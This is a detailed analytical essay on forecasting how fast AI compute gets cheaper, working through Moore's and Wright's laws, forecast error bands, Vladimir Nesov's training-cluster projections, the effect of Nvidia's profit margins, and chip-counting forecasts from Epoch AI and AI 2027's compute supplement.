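None of these series shows whether the memory shortage of 2026 has slowed or reversed the fall in the price of compute. Epoch AI was still reporting 1.49x in November 2026, but the underlying data stop at the end of 2025. The method would also miss a price rise on existing chips, because it gives every chip except the H100 a single price for its whole time on sale. If more expensive memory raised all chip prices by 20% in a year when compute per dollar would otherwise have improved 1.4x, the improvement would shrink to 1.17x, and prices would have to rise by more than 40% to reverse the trend.

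### Two laws that are hard to tell apart

Extrapolating any of these rates assumes that cost depends on time. Moore's law, in its general form, is

cost = c₀ × e^(−mt),

where c₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and m is the rate of improvement. Wright's law says instead that cost depends on experience:

cost = B × x^(−w),

where x is the total number of units ever produced, B is a constant and w measures how quickly producers learn. Each doubling of x multiplies the cost by 2^(−w).

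Sahal pointed out in 1979 that Wright's law and Moore's law give identical forecasts if cumulative production grows exponentially. If cumulative production x grows as e^(gt), Wright's law, cost = constant × x^(−w), becomes cost = constant × e^(−wgt). This is Moore's law with cost falling at the exponential rate m = wg.

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested both laws and four alternatives on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data. They used hindcasting, which means fitting each law only to the data available by some past year and comparing its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. The differences between technologies were about ten times as large as the differences between laws, so knowing which technology is being forecast matters more than choosing the right formula.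 The error, measured in logarithms, grew more than proportionally with the number of years ahead.

The two laws nearly tied because production had grown roughly exponentially in almost every case, which made them hard to tell apart using the data. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that their forecasts usually err in the same direction and by similar amounts. Averaging the forecasts therefore does little to reduce the error.

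Moore's law and Wright's law would give different forecasts if chip production grew more slowly, as it might if capex levels off. Epoch AI reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5x a year. Suppose cumulative production grows at that rate while price-performance improves 1.4x a year. Then the Wright's law exponent is w = ln 1.4 / ln 2.5 = 0.37, and each doubling of cumulative production cuts the cost by 22%. If production growth dropped to 1.5x a year, Wright's law would predict that price-performance improves 1.5^0.37 = 1.16x a year, while Moore's law would still predict 1.4x.

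This calculation is flawed because production measured in computing power grows partly because chips get cheaper. But it shows that a forecaster who expects investment to level off shouldn't automatically assume price-performance will keep improving at the old rate.

### A ten-year forecast with an error band

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how wrong a Moore's-law forecast is likely to be. They treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift, so each year it moves by the average rate of improvement plus a random shock. A year of unusually slow improvement therefore raises the expected cost in every later year, whereas in an ordinary trend-line model the cost would return to the line.

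They began with 66 technologies, kept the 53 that had clearly improved, and made about 6,400 hindcasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only five yearly changes in cost. The squared error grew roughly in proportion to

τ + τ²/m,

where τ is the number of years ahead and m is now the number of yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term comes from future shocks and the second from having misjudged the trend. A good or bad year also tends to carry over into the next. Farmer and Lafond represent this with a parameter θ, and θ = 0.63 best matched the errors they observed. The standard deviation of the forecast error, in natural logarithms, is then

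σ = K × √(A / (1 + θ²)), with A = −2θ + (1 + 2θ(m − 1)/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m).

K, the size of a typical yearly shock, is larger for technologies that improve faster. Across the 53 technologies, K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement.

Take growth of 1.4x a year, estimated from 15 years of GPU data. The rate is ln 1.4 = 0.336, so K = 0.02 + 0.76 × 0.336 = 0.276. For a forecast ten years ahead:

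- τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/15 = 16.7
- A = −1.26 + 2.57 × 16.7 = 41.6
- σ = 0.276 × √(41.6 / 1.40) = 1.5

The central forecast is a 29-fold gain (1.4¹⁰). A 90% band extends 1.645σ on either side in logarithms, so its ends are the central forecast divided by about 12 and multiplied by about 12.

| Years ahead | Central gain per dollar | 90% band |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0x | 0.9x to 4.5x |
| 5 | 5.4x | 1.2x to 25x |
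| 10 | 29x | 2.4x to 344x |

Compounding the ends of the 95% confidence interval for AI GPUs over ten years implies that compute will get 9 to 90 times cheaper. This range is much wider than forecasters usually give, but it covers only uncertainty about the past trend and leaves out the ways the future might differ from it.

The band could still be too wide for chips. Most of the 53 technologies were chemicals, and only four were hardware. Transistors improved faster than almost anything else in the data, and their progress was unusually steady for such a fast rate. If GPU prices were as steady as transistors relative to their rate of improvement, the ten-year band would shrink to between 7x and 123x. If they were as erratic as DRAM, the main type of computer memory, the band would be slightly wider than in the table.

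On the other hand, Farmer and Lafond dropped technologies that hadn't clearly improved, such as nuclear power, so their data under-represent trends that stopped. The band also assumes 15 years of evidence. The latest chip series covers three years, which would make the term for error in the estimated trend five times as large at a ten-year horizon.

### Could the trend bend?

*Super-Exponential versus Exponential Growth in Compute Price-Performance*, a 2023 forum post, argues that rates of 1.3x or 1.4x are too low because they come from too short a period. Progress in each computing technology, from mechanical devices through relays and vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, started slowly, sped up and flattened, but the overall growth rate has risen since 1900. The post's fit to Kurzweil's chart gives a doubling time of 0.93 years in 2023, which was still shrinking. That would make compute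 about 1,000 times cheaper by 2030, compared with 10 times on an ordinary exponential. Nagy and colleagues also cite evidence that information technology has improved faster than exponentially over long periods.

However, the author fitted the curve by eye, and price-performance has since fallen well short of it. Doubling every 0.93 years would have raised price-performance almost eightfold between the start of 2023 and the end of 2025, but the average dollar spent on AI chips bought only 2.5 times as much compute. One reader, a former chip designer, replied with figures for the best-value hardware of each period, in which successive hundredfold gains took 6, 9 and 11 years, a slowdown from 2.2x to 1.5x a year. Some new technology may still restore the old curve, but the chart doesn't indicate when.

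Other readers of the post argued that physical limits will slow progress. Transistors can't be smaller than atoms. Stacking them in layers increases their number but not their efficiency, and most would have to stay off to avoid overheating. Thermodynamics also sets a minimum energy for erasing a bit of information, and one reader put the practical minimum at about 100 times the thermal energy scale (kT), or 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules at room temperature.

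The energy limit is probably distant. The most efficient chip in the 2023 hardware study used about 3.3 × 10⁻¹² joules per 32-bit operation, eight million times the practical minimum for erasing one bit. An operation erases many bits. If we guess that it erases 10,000, efficiency could still improve 800-fold, which would take 29 years at the recent pace of one doubling every three years. The size of atoms is a nearer problem, though the chip designer expected it to slow progress for a while rather than stop it.

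Compute can also keep getting cheaper after transistors stop improving. Cotra's breakdown, which *Transformative AI and Compute* summarises, projects a 144-fold improvement over about 20 years, or 1.28x a year, with only a factor of 3 coming from better transistors. Designing chips around deep learning contributes a factor of 6. Slower progress contributes the remaining factor of 8, because chip makers can spread research costs over more years of sales, buyers can use each chip for longer, and mass production brings further savings. Keeping chips for longer lowers the cost per FLOP but doesn't change FLOP/s per dollar, so a forecaster has to check which of the two a projection uses.

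Another objection is that new chip designs make any single trend line unreliable. Groq and Cerebras, for example, build memory into the processor, which removes much of the time spent waiting for data. So two chips with the same rated FLOP/s can do very different amounts of useful work. Epoch AI leaves both companies' chips out of its series, along with the chips that Microsoft and Meta design for themselves.

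So far, the omission probably matters little, because most of the money still goes to Nvidia's GPUs. A new design also affects the average only as buyers switch to it, and the switch causes a single jump. The TPU v6e offers about 2.6 times as much computation per dollar as the average chip sold in late 2025. If all spending moved to chips that good, the average would rise at once by as much as it would in just under three years at 1.4x a year. Growth after that would depend on how fast the new design improved. A forecaster who expects such a switch should therefore add it as a separate step, with its own date and probability, without changing the yearly rate.

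## A worked forecast, and what chip makers' profit margins do to it

Vladimir Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, combined growth in spending and price-performance into a short forecast for the systems that train the largest models. He found that they might become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, and that a second increase of that size would take until about 2050.

The second half of the forecast assumes that AI doesn't become a transformative commercial success by about 2029, and that investors therefore stop paying for ever larger systems. Nesov doesn't particularly expect this, but he can't confidently rule it out.

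### The calculation

Nesov starts from three systems, two years apart. Speeds are peak speeds at 16 bits.

| Year | System | Chips | FLOP/s per chip | Total FLOP/s | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-4 | 24,000 A100s | 0.3 × 10¹⁵ | 7.2 × 10¹⁸ | not used |
| 2024 | Grok 3, GPT-4.5 | 100,000 H100s | 1 × 10¹⁵ | 1 × 10²⁰ | $4–5 billion |
| 2026 | OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas | 400,000–500,000 Blackwell chips | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.1 × 10²¹ | $22–28 billion |

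He assumes that each system trains a model for three and a half months at 40% of its peak speed, which gives roughly 2 × 10²⁵, 3 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The growth rates are:

- Compute: total speed rises about 160-fold in four years, and 160^(1/4) = 3.55x a year.
- Cost: $25 billion ÷ $4.5 billion = 5.6 in two years, or 2.35x a year.
- Price-performance: 10¹⁵ FLOP/s costs about $45,000 with H100s. A Blackwell chip costs $55,000 but does 2.5 times as much, so the same speed costs $22,000. Price-performance doubles in two years, or 1.42x a year.

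If the cost trend continues from 2026, a 2028 system would cost $25 billion × 2.35² ≈ $140 billion, and a 2030 system would cost $140 billion × 2.35² ≈ $770 billion. Nesov considers the 2028 figure borderline plausible. He thinks the 2030 system probably can't be built unless AI becomes much more capable first.

If spending stops growing in 2028, compute can grow only as fast as it gets cheaper. At 1.4x a year, another 2,000-fold rise takes

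ln 2,000 / ln 1.4 = 22.6 years.

Nesov calls this 3.7 times slower than the current pace, based on the logarithms of the growth factors (1.27 for 3.55x and 0.34 for 1.4x).

The arithmetic holds up, apart from a small mismatch in time periods. The 3.55x annual growth in compute covers four years, while the cost and price-performance rates cover only the last two. Multiplying those two rates gives 2.35 × 1.42 = 3.34x a year, which is lower because compute grew faster from 2022 to 2024 than from 2024 to 2026. Using 3.34x after 2026 would make the total increase by 2028 about 1,750-fold instead of 2,000-fold.

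The $140 billion system is more plausible when its cost is spread over two years. Nvidia brings out a major new generation every two years, so a company can spend about two years of capex on one system, which here means $70 billion a year. *Thoughts on the AI buildout*, an essay on Dwarkesh Patel's site, puts the combined capex behind OpenAI and Anthropic at around $100 billion in 2025, most of which Amazon and Microsoft spent on their behalf.

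### Later costs and plans

The weakest number in the calculation is the cost of the 2026 system. Nesov treated $4 million per rack of 72 Blackwell chips as an all-in price. His later *Musings on Reported Cost of Compute (Oct 2025)* (2025) puts servers, networking and labour at $30–35 billion for a one-gigawatt (GW) site, which can power about 400,000 of these chips. Buildings, cooling and power equipment add $10–15 billion. The midpoint of the total is $45 billion, almost twice his original figure.

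The higher cost also lowers the estimate of price-performance growth. In the comments under his first post, Nesov breaks down the cost of an H100 system into $33,800 per chip for servers, about $10,000 for networking and $5,000 for land, buildings, cooling and power. Comparing only the servers, which cost about $50,000 per chip for Blackwell, gives growth of 1.30x a year. Comparing whole systems gives 1.04x. That is probably too low, because $5,000 per chip for the H100 site implies only about $3 billion per gigawatt for land, buildings, cooling and power. Using the later figure of $12.5 billion per gigawatt for both sites gives 1.18x. The original estimate of 1.42x, which Nesov noted was close to Epoch AI's long-run trend, was higher partly because it left more costs out of the Blackwell price than out of the H100 price.

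In *Model size scaling in 2023–2031* (2026), Nesov estimates that Rubin, Nvidia's next generation, does 3.5 times as many 4-bit operations per second as Blackwell, while an hour of its time in a data centre costs about 1.9 times as much. Price-performance at 4 bits therefore improves 1.8-fold, or about 1.35x a year over two years. By the same estimates, 16-bit computation costs about a fifth more on Rubin than on Blackwell, because Nvidia concentrated the improvement on shorter number formats. Forecasters will now disagree about whether price-performance is improving, depending on whether they extend the 16-bit or the 4-bit trend.

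The 2026 post also revises the plans. The table lists the power that Nesov expects a leading company to devote to pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. The last column multiplies that power by $45 billion per gigawatt for Blackwell and by a rate 20% higher for later chips, in line with his guess for the running cost of a Rubin site.

| Model year | Power for pretraining | Training compute, mostly 8-bit | Approximate cost of the system |
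|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 1 GW | 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP | $45 billion |
| 2028 | 3 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $135 billion |
| 2029 | 5 GW | 8 × 10²⁸ FLOP | $270 billion |
| 2030 | 7 GW | 1 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $380 billion |
| 2031 | 11 GW | 2.2 × 10²⁹ FLOP | $590 billion |

The hardware has to be running by the end of the year before the model appears, so the 2029 model needs its 5 GW in late 2028. The late 2028 system now costs $270 billion instead of $140 billion, and the late 2030 system costs $590 billion instead of $770 billion. From late 2026 to late 2028, cost grows about 2.4x a year and compute 3.7x. Over the next two years, cost grows 1.5x a year and compute 1.7x. The slowdown still begins around 2028, but it is milder than the original fall to 1.4x because spending keeps growing.

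These plans fit what OpenAI has told investors. Nesov assumes that a leading company will have 10 GW for all its work at the end of 2027, 17 GW a year later and 28 GW at the end of 2029. By his 2025 figures, a cloud provider would charge about $12 billion a year per gigawatt, so the company would pay about $120 billion in 2028, $204 billion in 2029 and $336 billion in 2030. OpenAI's July projection, spread over the years at constant growth, gives $135 billion, $222 billion and $366 billion. The agreement is encouraging, though both sets of numbers probably reflect the same contracts.

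Construction could still delay them. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* points out that xAI built its Colossus cluster of over 100,000 H100s in 122 days, while Meta's Hyperion site, at more than 1.5 GW, will take four to five years. A company that plans to have 5 GW in late 2028 would need to have started building already, and will probably have to link several sites.

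### Changing one input at a time

Each row of the next table changes one of Nesov's original inputs and keeps the rest. The last column assumes that spending stops growing in 2028, except in rows that change this assumption.

| Change | Cost of 2028 system | Cost of 2030 system on trend | Years after 2028 for another 2,000-fold rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $140 billion | $770 billion | 22.6 |
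| 2026 system costs $45 billion | $250 billion | $1.4 trillion | 22.6 |
| Cost grows 2.0x a year | $100 billion | $400 billion | 22.6 |
| Cost grows 2.7x a year | $180 billion | $1.3 trillion | 22.6 |
| Price-performance grows 1.2x a year | $140 billion | $770 billion | 41.7 |
| Price-performance grows 1.3x a year | $140 billion | $770 billion | 29.0 |
| Price-performance grows 1.5x a year | $140 billion | $770 billion | 18.7 |
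| Spending grows 1.1x a year after 2028 | $140 billion | $770 billion | 17.6 |
| Spending stops growing in 2030 | $140 billion | $770 billion | 17.1 |

The cost inputs determine whether anyone can afford the 2028 system, but they don't affect how long the slowdown after it lasts. Lowering the price-performance figure from 1.5x to 1.2x, roughly the range of published estimates, more than doubles the length of the slowdown.

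Flat spending is also an extreme assumption, and Nesov relaxed it in the comments. The largest projects of the dot-com boom cost $19–26 billion in 2025 dollars, and 25 years later the biggest technology companies could each afford about $80 billion of capex a year, three to four times as much. He applied a similar ratio to the $140 billion system and assumed a training system could use two years of capex, which gives $840 billion for a system in 2050. The extra money brings the second 2,000-fold rise forward by about five years, to 2045. Steady spending growth of 1.1x a year would give a similar result, though Nesov expects a crash in the early 2030s followed by faster growth from a lower level.

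### Scenarios in place of one number

Varying one input at a time doesn't show which inputs are likely to move together. Epoch AI addressed this in its 2025 projection of model counts by running three scenarios. It first estimated the compute used in each year's largest training run by multiplying investment in the cluster by price-performance and by the length of the run. It then distributed the year's other notable models below that run, following the pattern since 2010, and counted how many exceeded thresholds such as 10²⁶ FLOP.

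| | Conservative | Median | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware cost of the largest cluster in 2030 | $30 billion | $200 billion | $1 trillion |
| Notable models released in 2030 | 68 | 162 | 310 |
| Of these, models with over a tenth of the largest run's compute | 3 | 11 | 56 |
| Total models above 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |
| First model above 10²⁸ FLOP | 2029 | 2028 | 2027 |

In the conservative scenario, companies finish the clusters they are already building and then stop expanding because AI disappoints them. In the median scenario, investment keeps growing at its historical rate of about 3x a year until 2030. In the aggressive scenario, investors believe AI will soon automate much of the economy.

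Investment differs by a factor of 33 between the extreme scenarios, but the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP differs by a factor of less than nine. A run of that size will be ordinary by 2030, so the budget of the largest run has little effect on this count, though it matters a great deal for models near the frontier. The conservative scenario already looks too pessimistic, since by Nesov's cost figures the hardware for a single gigawatt site costs $30–35 billion.

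The scenarios also helped Epoch AI catch an inconsistency. In the first version, the largest cluster cost $300 billion in the median scenario and $2 trillion in the aggressive one. Epoch AI lowered both figures after finding that the training runs would together need an unreasonable amount of electricity. Even the revised aggressive scenario needs about 700 GW for training alone, whereas forecasts for all AI in 2030 centre on about 100 GW. Epoch AI calls this scenario plausible but unlikely.

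All three scenarios use the same range of price-performance, and Epoch AI acknowledges that it doesn't model how investment affects hardware. It therefore assumes that a chip costs the same in a $1 trillion boom as in a slump, which is doubtful when one company sells most of the chips and keeps about three-quarters of the price as gross profit.

### How the margin enters the price

Gross margin is the share of a product's price left after the direct cost of producing it. The price of a training system is therefore

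system price = other costs + chip production cost / (1 − gross margin).

A chip that costs $1 to produce sells for $2 at a 50% margin and for $4 at a 75% margin. The formula uses the chip seller's margin. The margins AI developers earn on their own services instead affect how much money they can reinvest.

Suppose a system costs $100 million, of which chips account for $60 million, and the chip maker's margin is 75%. The chips then cost $15 million to produce. If the margin falls to 50%, their price falls to $30 million and the system costs $70 million, or 30% less. The same budget then buys 1.43 times as much compute. If compute per dollar ordinarily grows 1.4x a year, that gain would otherwise take ln 1.43 / ln 1.4 = 1.06 years, so the lower margin is worth about one year of ordinary progress.

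When chip makers' profit margins rise, chip prices understate technical progress. If the margin goes from 60% to 75%, the price per dollar of production cost rises from $2.50 to $4, a factor of 1.6. Suppose this happens over three years in which engineers get 1.4 times as much computation from each dollar of production cost every year. After three years, a dollar of production cost yields 2.74 times as much computation, but a dollar spent on chips buys only 2.74 ÷ 1.6 = 1.71 times as much. A forecaster who looks at prices will measure progress of 1.2x a year.

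Extending that 1.2x assumes that the margin will keep rising at the same pace, to 84% after another three years and 90% after six. Customers would look for other suppliers long before then. Once the margin stops rising, price-performance grows 1.4x a year again, and it grows faster while the margin is falling. So it helps to estimate progress in production cost first and then make a separate assumption about the margin.

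### Why spending and price move together

Chip makers need years to expand factories and secure more memory, so when orders surge, customers compete for a limited number of chips in the short run. Suppose customers double their spending in a year but factories can make only 1.6 times as many chips. Customers get 1.6 times as much compute, and the average price per chip rises by a factor of 2 ÷ 1.6 = 1.25. If production costs per chip don't change, a 60% profit margin becomes 68%.

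In a slump, the same mechanism helps buyers. If customers cut spending by 30% and the chip maker lowers its prices enough to sell as many chips as before, a 75% margin falls to 64% and the amount of compute sold stays the same. A forecaster who assumes that prices don't depend on spending will overestimate compute in the boom and underestimate it in the slump.

Lower spending can also slow improvements in chips. One reader of Nesov's post argued that if spending on chips levels off, chip makers' research budgets will too, and gains in hardware efficiency might drop to nearly zero. Nesov replied that he uses 1.4x as an anchor because the price-performance trend has lasted for decades, even though people could rarely say in advance what would sustain it. He agreed that the slowdown would be even greater if the trend stopped, but expected spending to keep growing somewhat as more people use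 AI.

So a slump can push the price of compute in both directions. Lower margins cut the price once, but slower engineering means the price falls more slowly every year afterwards. If price-performance growth fell from 1.4x to 1.3x a year, the slowdown would cancel out a 30% price cut in just under five years.

### How much could falling margins save?

The sharpest disagreement under Nesov's post was about chip makers' profit margins. One commenter used the number of chips that factories can produce to estimate that compute would grow 1.56x a year after the slowdown, compared with Nesov's 1.4x. The commenter suspected that Nesov had exaggerated the slowdown by holding margins fixed, since they should collapse when investment growth slows. But the commenter conceded that a one-time fall in margins couldn't fully explain a difference in long-run growth.

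Nesov answered with a deliberately generous upper limit on the effect of lower margins. An H100 system costs about $49,000 per chip, of which the server accounts for $33,800. If 90% of the server's price were gross margin and all of it disappeared, the system would cost about $30,000 less per chip, a cut of 62%. He rounded this to 60% and calculated that it would shorten the 22.5 years by 2.8. He also pointed out that if margins fell before 2029, the extra compute would arrive during the boom, making the years after 2030 look even slower by comparison.

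Another commenter thought that Nvidia's margins might mostly disappear by 2030, making data centres 30–60% cheaper depending on how much of the cost is GPUs. If Nvidia's margin is 75%, removing all of it would cut the cost of the chips by three-quarters. Data centres would then be 30% cheaper if chips made up 40% of their cost, and 60% cheaper if chips made up 80%. Nesov later put the cost of Nvidia's servers at about $20 billion per gigawatt, out of a total of $40–50 billion, or 40–50%. At that share, the saving would be 30–38%, which supports only the low end of the commenter's range.

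Even this may be too high, because Nvidia doesn't make everything in the servers. Nesov uses a 70% margin and puts Nvidia's gross profit at up to $14 billion per gigawatt. That is 31% of the price of a $45 billion site, but about 25% of what an AI company would pay to rent it for five years, because the rent also covers electricity, maintenance and the cloud provider's profit.

The table applies the formula to several cases, with production costs held constant. The 44% share corresponds to $20 billion of chips and servers in a $45 billion site.

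| Chips' share of system price | Change in margin | Change in system price | Equivalent progress at 1.4x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 75% to 50% | −30% | 1.1 years gained |
| 44% | 75% to 50% | −22% | 0.7 years gained |
| 60% | 75% to 0% | −45% | 1.8 years gained |
| 44% | 75% to 0% | −33% | 1.2 years gained |
| 69% (Nesov's upper limit) | 90% to 0% | −62% | 2.9 years gained |
| 60% | 60% to 75% | +36% | 0.9 years lost |

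A fall in margins saves the same number of years whether the target is 10 times or 2,000 times today's compute, but faster yearly progress saves more years the larger the target. Raising the growth of price-performance from 1.4x to 1.5x a year saves 3.9 of the 22.6 years in Nesov's scenario, more than eliminating even the highest margin would.

A one-time gain spread over many years can look like a lasting one. The commenter who counted chips also predicted that price-performance would grow 1.4x a year until 2045, partly because Nvidia's falling margin would provide a fourfold gain. Cutting the margin from 75% to zero would make a chip four times cheaper, but if chips make up 44% of a system's price, the whole system would become only 1.5 times cheaper. Over 20 years, that adds 2% a year instead of 7%. Correcting this would lower the commenter's forecast for whole systems from 1.4x to about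 1.34x a year, and the 2% would end after 2045.

### Margins at the end of 2026

Nvidia reported a gross margin of 74.8% for the quarter that ended in October 2026, compared with 75.0% in the previous quarter and 73.4% a year earlier. These margins are for the whole company, but data centres bring in 93% of its revenue. Revenue doubled over the year, to $115.8 billion, while the price per dollar of production cost rose by less than 6%. Very little of the extra spending went into a higher margin, so treating spending and price as independent would have worked well enough over that year.

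The accounts also give a rough idea of production costs. A margin of 74.8% on sales of $115.8 billion means that Nvidia spent about $29 billion making and buying what it sold. At that ratio, a $26,000 H100 would cost about $6,500 to produce, although the margin on a particular chip may differ from the company's average.

Nvidia's gross margin can't stay at zero for long, because the company has to pay for research and other operating expenses out of it, and these came to $9.2 billion in the quarter. At the same sales volume, Nvidia would break even at a gross margin of about 24%, with prices at a third of their current level. If chips made up 44% of a site's cost, the site would then cost about 29% less, which is worth one year of progress. Larger savings would require cheaper production or lower profits elsewhere in the supply chain.

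Nvidia expects its margin to fall to 71–72% in the quarter to January 2027 and to be 72–73% in the following financial year, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). The margin is falling because components cost more and Nvidia is absorbing the increase on orders for which it had already agreed a price. If prices stay the same, a fall from 74.8% to 71.5% means that production costs have risen by 13%. Customers save nothing, and Nvidia plans new prices for the next financial year to recover some of the cost, so the falling margin suggests that compute will become more expensive. Raising the margin from 71.5% to 72.5% would take a price increase of about 4% if production costs stopped rising.

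Much of the pressure comes from memory. *The Visible Alpha AI Monitor H1 2026 update* (Otto, 2026) reports that demand for memory drove up prices in the first half of the year. Between March and August, analysts raised their forecasts of DRAM revenue at Micron, a memory maker, by 16.5% for the 2026 financial year and 50% for 2027. They raised their forecasts of its gross profit on DRAM by more, which implies that they expect its margin to widen.

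So "chip production cost" in the formula includes other companies' profits. If memory made up 40% of Nvidia's production cost (an invented share), a one-third rise in memory prices would explain the whole 13% increase. Part of the profit on an AI system is moving from Nvidia to its suppliers, and Nvidia records it as a cost. If memory makers later expand production and their margins shrink, buyers could get another one-time price cut even if Nvidia's margin doesn't change.

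Nvidia's commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity reached $390 billion in October 2026, up from $119 billion two quarters earlier. It has to spend $203 billion of this in the financial year to January 2028 and $92 billion in the year after. Nvidia would still owe this money if demand fell, so it would have a strong reason to lower prices and keep selling, as in the slump example, instead of making fewer chips.

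Competition from buyers with their own chips could reduce margins even without a slump. Google has TPUs and Amazon has Trainium, and both supply them to AI developers. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies grew 71% over the year, while sales to its other data-centre customers, who mostly lack their own chips, grew 195%. The gap may mean that the big buyers are shifting some spending to their own chips, but sales to the other customers also started from a much lower level. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's interim chief executive largely avoided the question when an analyst asked whether the company would accept lower margins to defend its market share against these chips.

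A buyer who switches away from Nvidia doesn't necessarily save the margin that Nvidia loses. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal for up to a million TPUs, worth tens of billions of dollars and providing over a gigawatt. Nesov suggests this could mean about $12 billion a year for 1.2 GW, or $10 billion per gigawatt, only a little below the $11–13 billion he estimates for Nvidia-based compute. If the chips are Google's Ironwood model, Anthropic would get about twice as many operations per second from each gigawatt as OpenAI gets at Abilene. Nesov attributes this mainly to a newer manufacturing process, so most of the advantage would come from better engineering rather than a smaller margin.

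A reasonable forecast to 2030 keeps Nvidia's margin at 72–73% through 2027 and then allows for a fall. If the margin dropped to 50% over the next three years, and chips still made up 44% of the system price when the fall began, systems would become 20% cheaper. Price-performance would grow 1.5x a year during those three years, then return to growing 1.4x a year.

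## Counting chips instead of dollars

Profit margins can upset a forecast only if the forecast starts from money. The commenter under Nesov's post who expected compute to grow 1.56x a year after a slowdown started from factories instead:

computation per unit of chip area × chip area produced × share used in one training run × training time = training compute.

The formula contains no prices. Its units are FLOP/s per square millimetre × square millimetres × a percentage × seconds, which gives FLOP.

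The commenter posts as romeo and writes as a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. His numbers match those in the scenario's compute supplement, so he is almost certainly Romeo Dean, who wrote it.

Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, counts chips in H100-equivalents, so a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. One of his projected training runs lasts from July 2025 to February 2026, when the world has 18 million H100-equivalents. The leading developer uses 9% of them and puts 40% of its share into the run, which makes about 650,000. If each performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at peak, and the run lasts eight months (2.1 × 10⁷ seconds) at 30% of peak speed, the total is

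650,000 × 10¹⁵ × 2.1 × 10⁷ × 0.3 ≈ 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP.

This calculation uses all the chips in service, while the formula refers to chips produced. The two grow at the same rate only while production grows at a constant rate. If sales had been growing 2.5x a year and then levelled off, the number of chips in service would still grow 1.6x in the next year and 1.4x in the year after, ignoring chips that owners retire. A forecaster who assumes that compute stops growing when sales do will therefore overstate the slowdown.

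### Growth now and after a slowdown

For the three years to the end of 2027, romeo's growth factors are

1.35 (efficiency) × 1.65 (area) × 1.5 (share) = 3.3x a year,

which he rounds up to 3.4x. Nesov's dollar calculation gave 3.55x.

Dean gets the 1.35x by extending Epoch AI's historical trend in chip efficiency, and checks it against Nvidia's plans. In those plans, a Rubin chip is six times as fast as an H100 but has about 2.4 times the area, so performance per unit of area rises 2.5-fold over three years, or 1.36x a year. Dean gets the 1.65x by assuming that suppliers double their memory and packaging capacity every year, then dividing by 1.2 because newer chips are harder to make. The 1.5x is the yearly growth in the leading developer's share of the world's compute, which Dean expects to rise from about 5% in 2024 to as much as 20% in 2027.

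After a slowdown in investment, the share stops growing. The commenter expected production to grow 1.3x a year, limited by the construction of new factories, and efficiency to grow 1.2x. Compute would then grow 1.56x a year, so another 2,000-fold increase would take 17 years instead of Nesov's 22.6. Nesov then allowed spending to grow 1.1x a year, which brings growth in compute to 1.1 × 1.4 = 1.54x a year. The commenter concluded that they both found about 1.55x plausible for 2028 to 2045.

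They agree on the total, but the growth rates behind it require chip area to get cheaper faster than either of them expects. If spending grows 1.1x a year and chip area grows 1.3x, each dollar has to buy 1.18 times as much area every year, or about 17 times as much by 2045. Nesov thinks the cost per unit of area probably won't fall, because wafers (the silicon discs from which factories cut chips) are getting more complicated to produce. In a later comment, romeo estimated that area per dollar would grow 1.1x a year, partly through lower Nvidia margins, and raised his estimate for efficiency to 1.25x. If spending grows 1.1x, his later figures mean the total grows 1.51x a year and a second 2,000-fold rise takes 18 years. If area doesn't get cheaper, the total grows 1.38x a year and the rise takes 24 years.

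Nesov doubts that anyone can rebuild the price-performance trend from its parts so far ahead. That doubt is reasonable for 2045, but it means that the agreement on 1.55x gives little extra support to either forecast.

### Two objections

Nesov also doubted that world chip output is much help in estimating one company's budget. He called a company's share of the chip market "more like a ratio of two unrelated numbers", unless the share gets close to its limits.

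He is right in a slump, when factories could make more chips than customers want to pay for, so each customer's budget determines how many it gets. The physical formula leaves out prices, but the share still depends on spending. The factor of 1.5 is a forecast of how much faster the leading developer's spending will grow than everyone else's.

The objection is weaker in a boom, because neither a developer's share nor a training run's can keep growing for long. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) estimates that training compute has grown 4–5x a year since 2010, while the computing power of chips sold is now growing about 2.5x a year. The remaining 1.6–2x a year has to come from using more of the chips on one run, running them for longer, or switching to shorter number formats. Dean's example run uses 3.6% of the world's compute. If concentrating chips were the only way to fill the gap, a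 single run would go from that share to all of the world's compute in five to seven years, leaving none to serve customers.

The efficiency factor is also open to the objection, raised earlier against Nesov's 1.4x, that flat chip sales would mean flat research budgets. Most of the 1.35x came from packing transistors more densely, which the industry achieved by increasing its research budgets exponentially. The commenter who made the objection allowed that phone sales might fund enough research. Nesov added that chip research takes many years to reach products, so research funded in the 2020s might still improve chips in the 2030s.

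If the research budget leveled off at a high level, efficiency gains would probably slow, because each improvement tends to cost more than the last. I wouldn't expect them to stop, since the budget would still pay for some progress. If efficiency grew 1.1x a year instead of 1.2x, romeo's 1.56x would become 1.43x and the second 2,000-fold rise would take 21 years, or 29 with no efficiency gains. New factories also cost money, so growth in production would probably slow at the same time. Multiplying separate estimates for efficiency and area hides that both depend on spending.

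### How many chips companies are selling

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* has the most useful series for this method. In October 2026, Isabel Juniewicz and Josh You reported that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5x a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew roughly 6x, as Nvidia's H100 met the demand that followed ChatGPT. Epoch AI sees some evidence of a further slowdown since 2024, but it isn't statistically significant. The slowdown may also be a lull between chip generations, since Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July.

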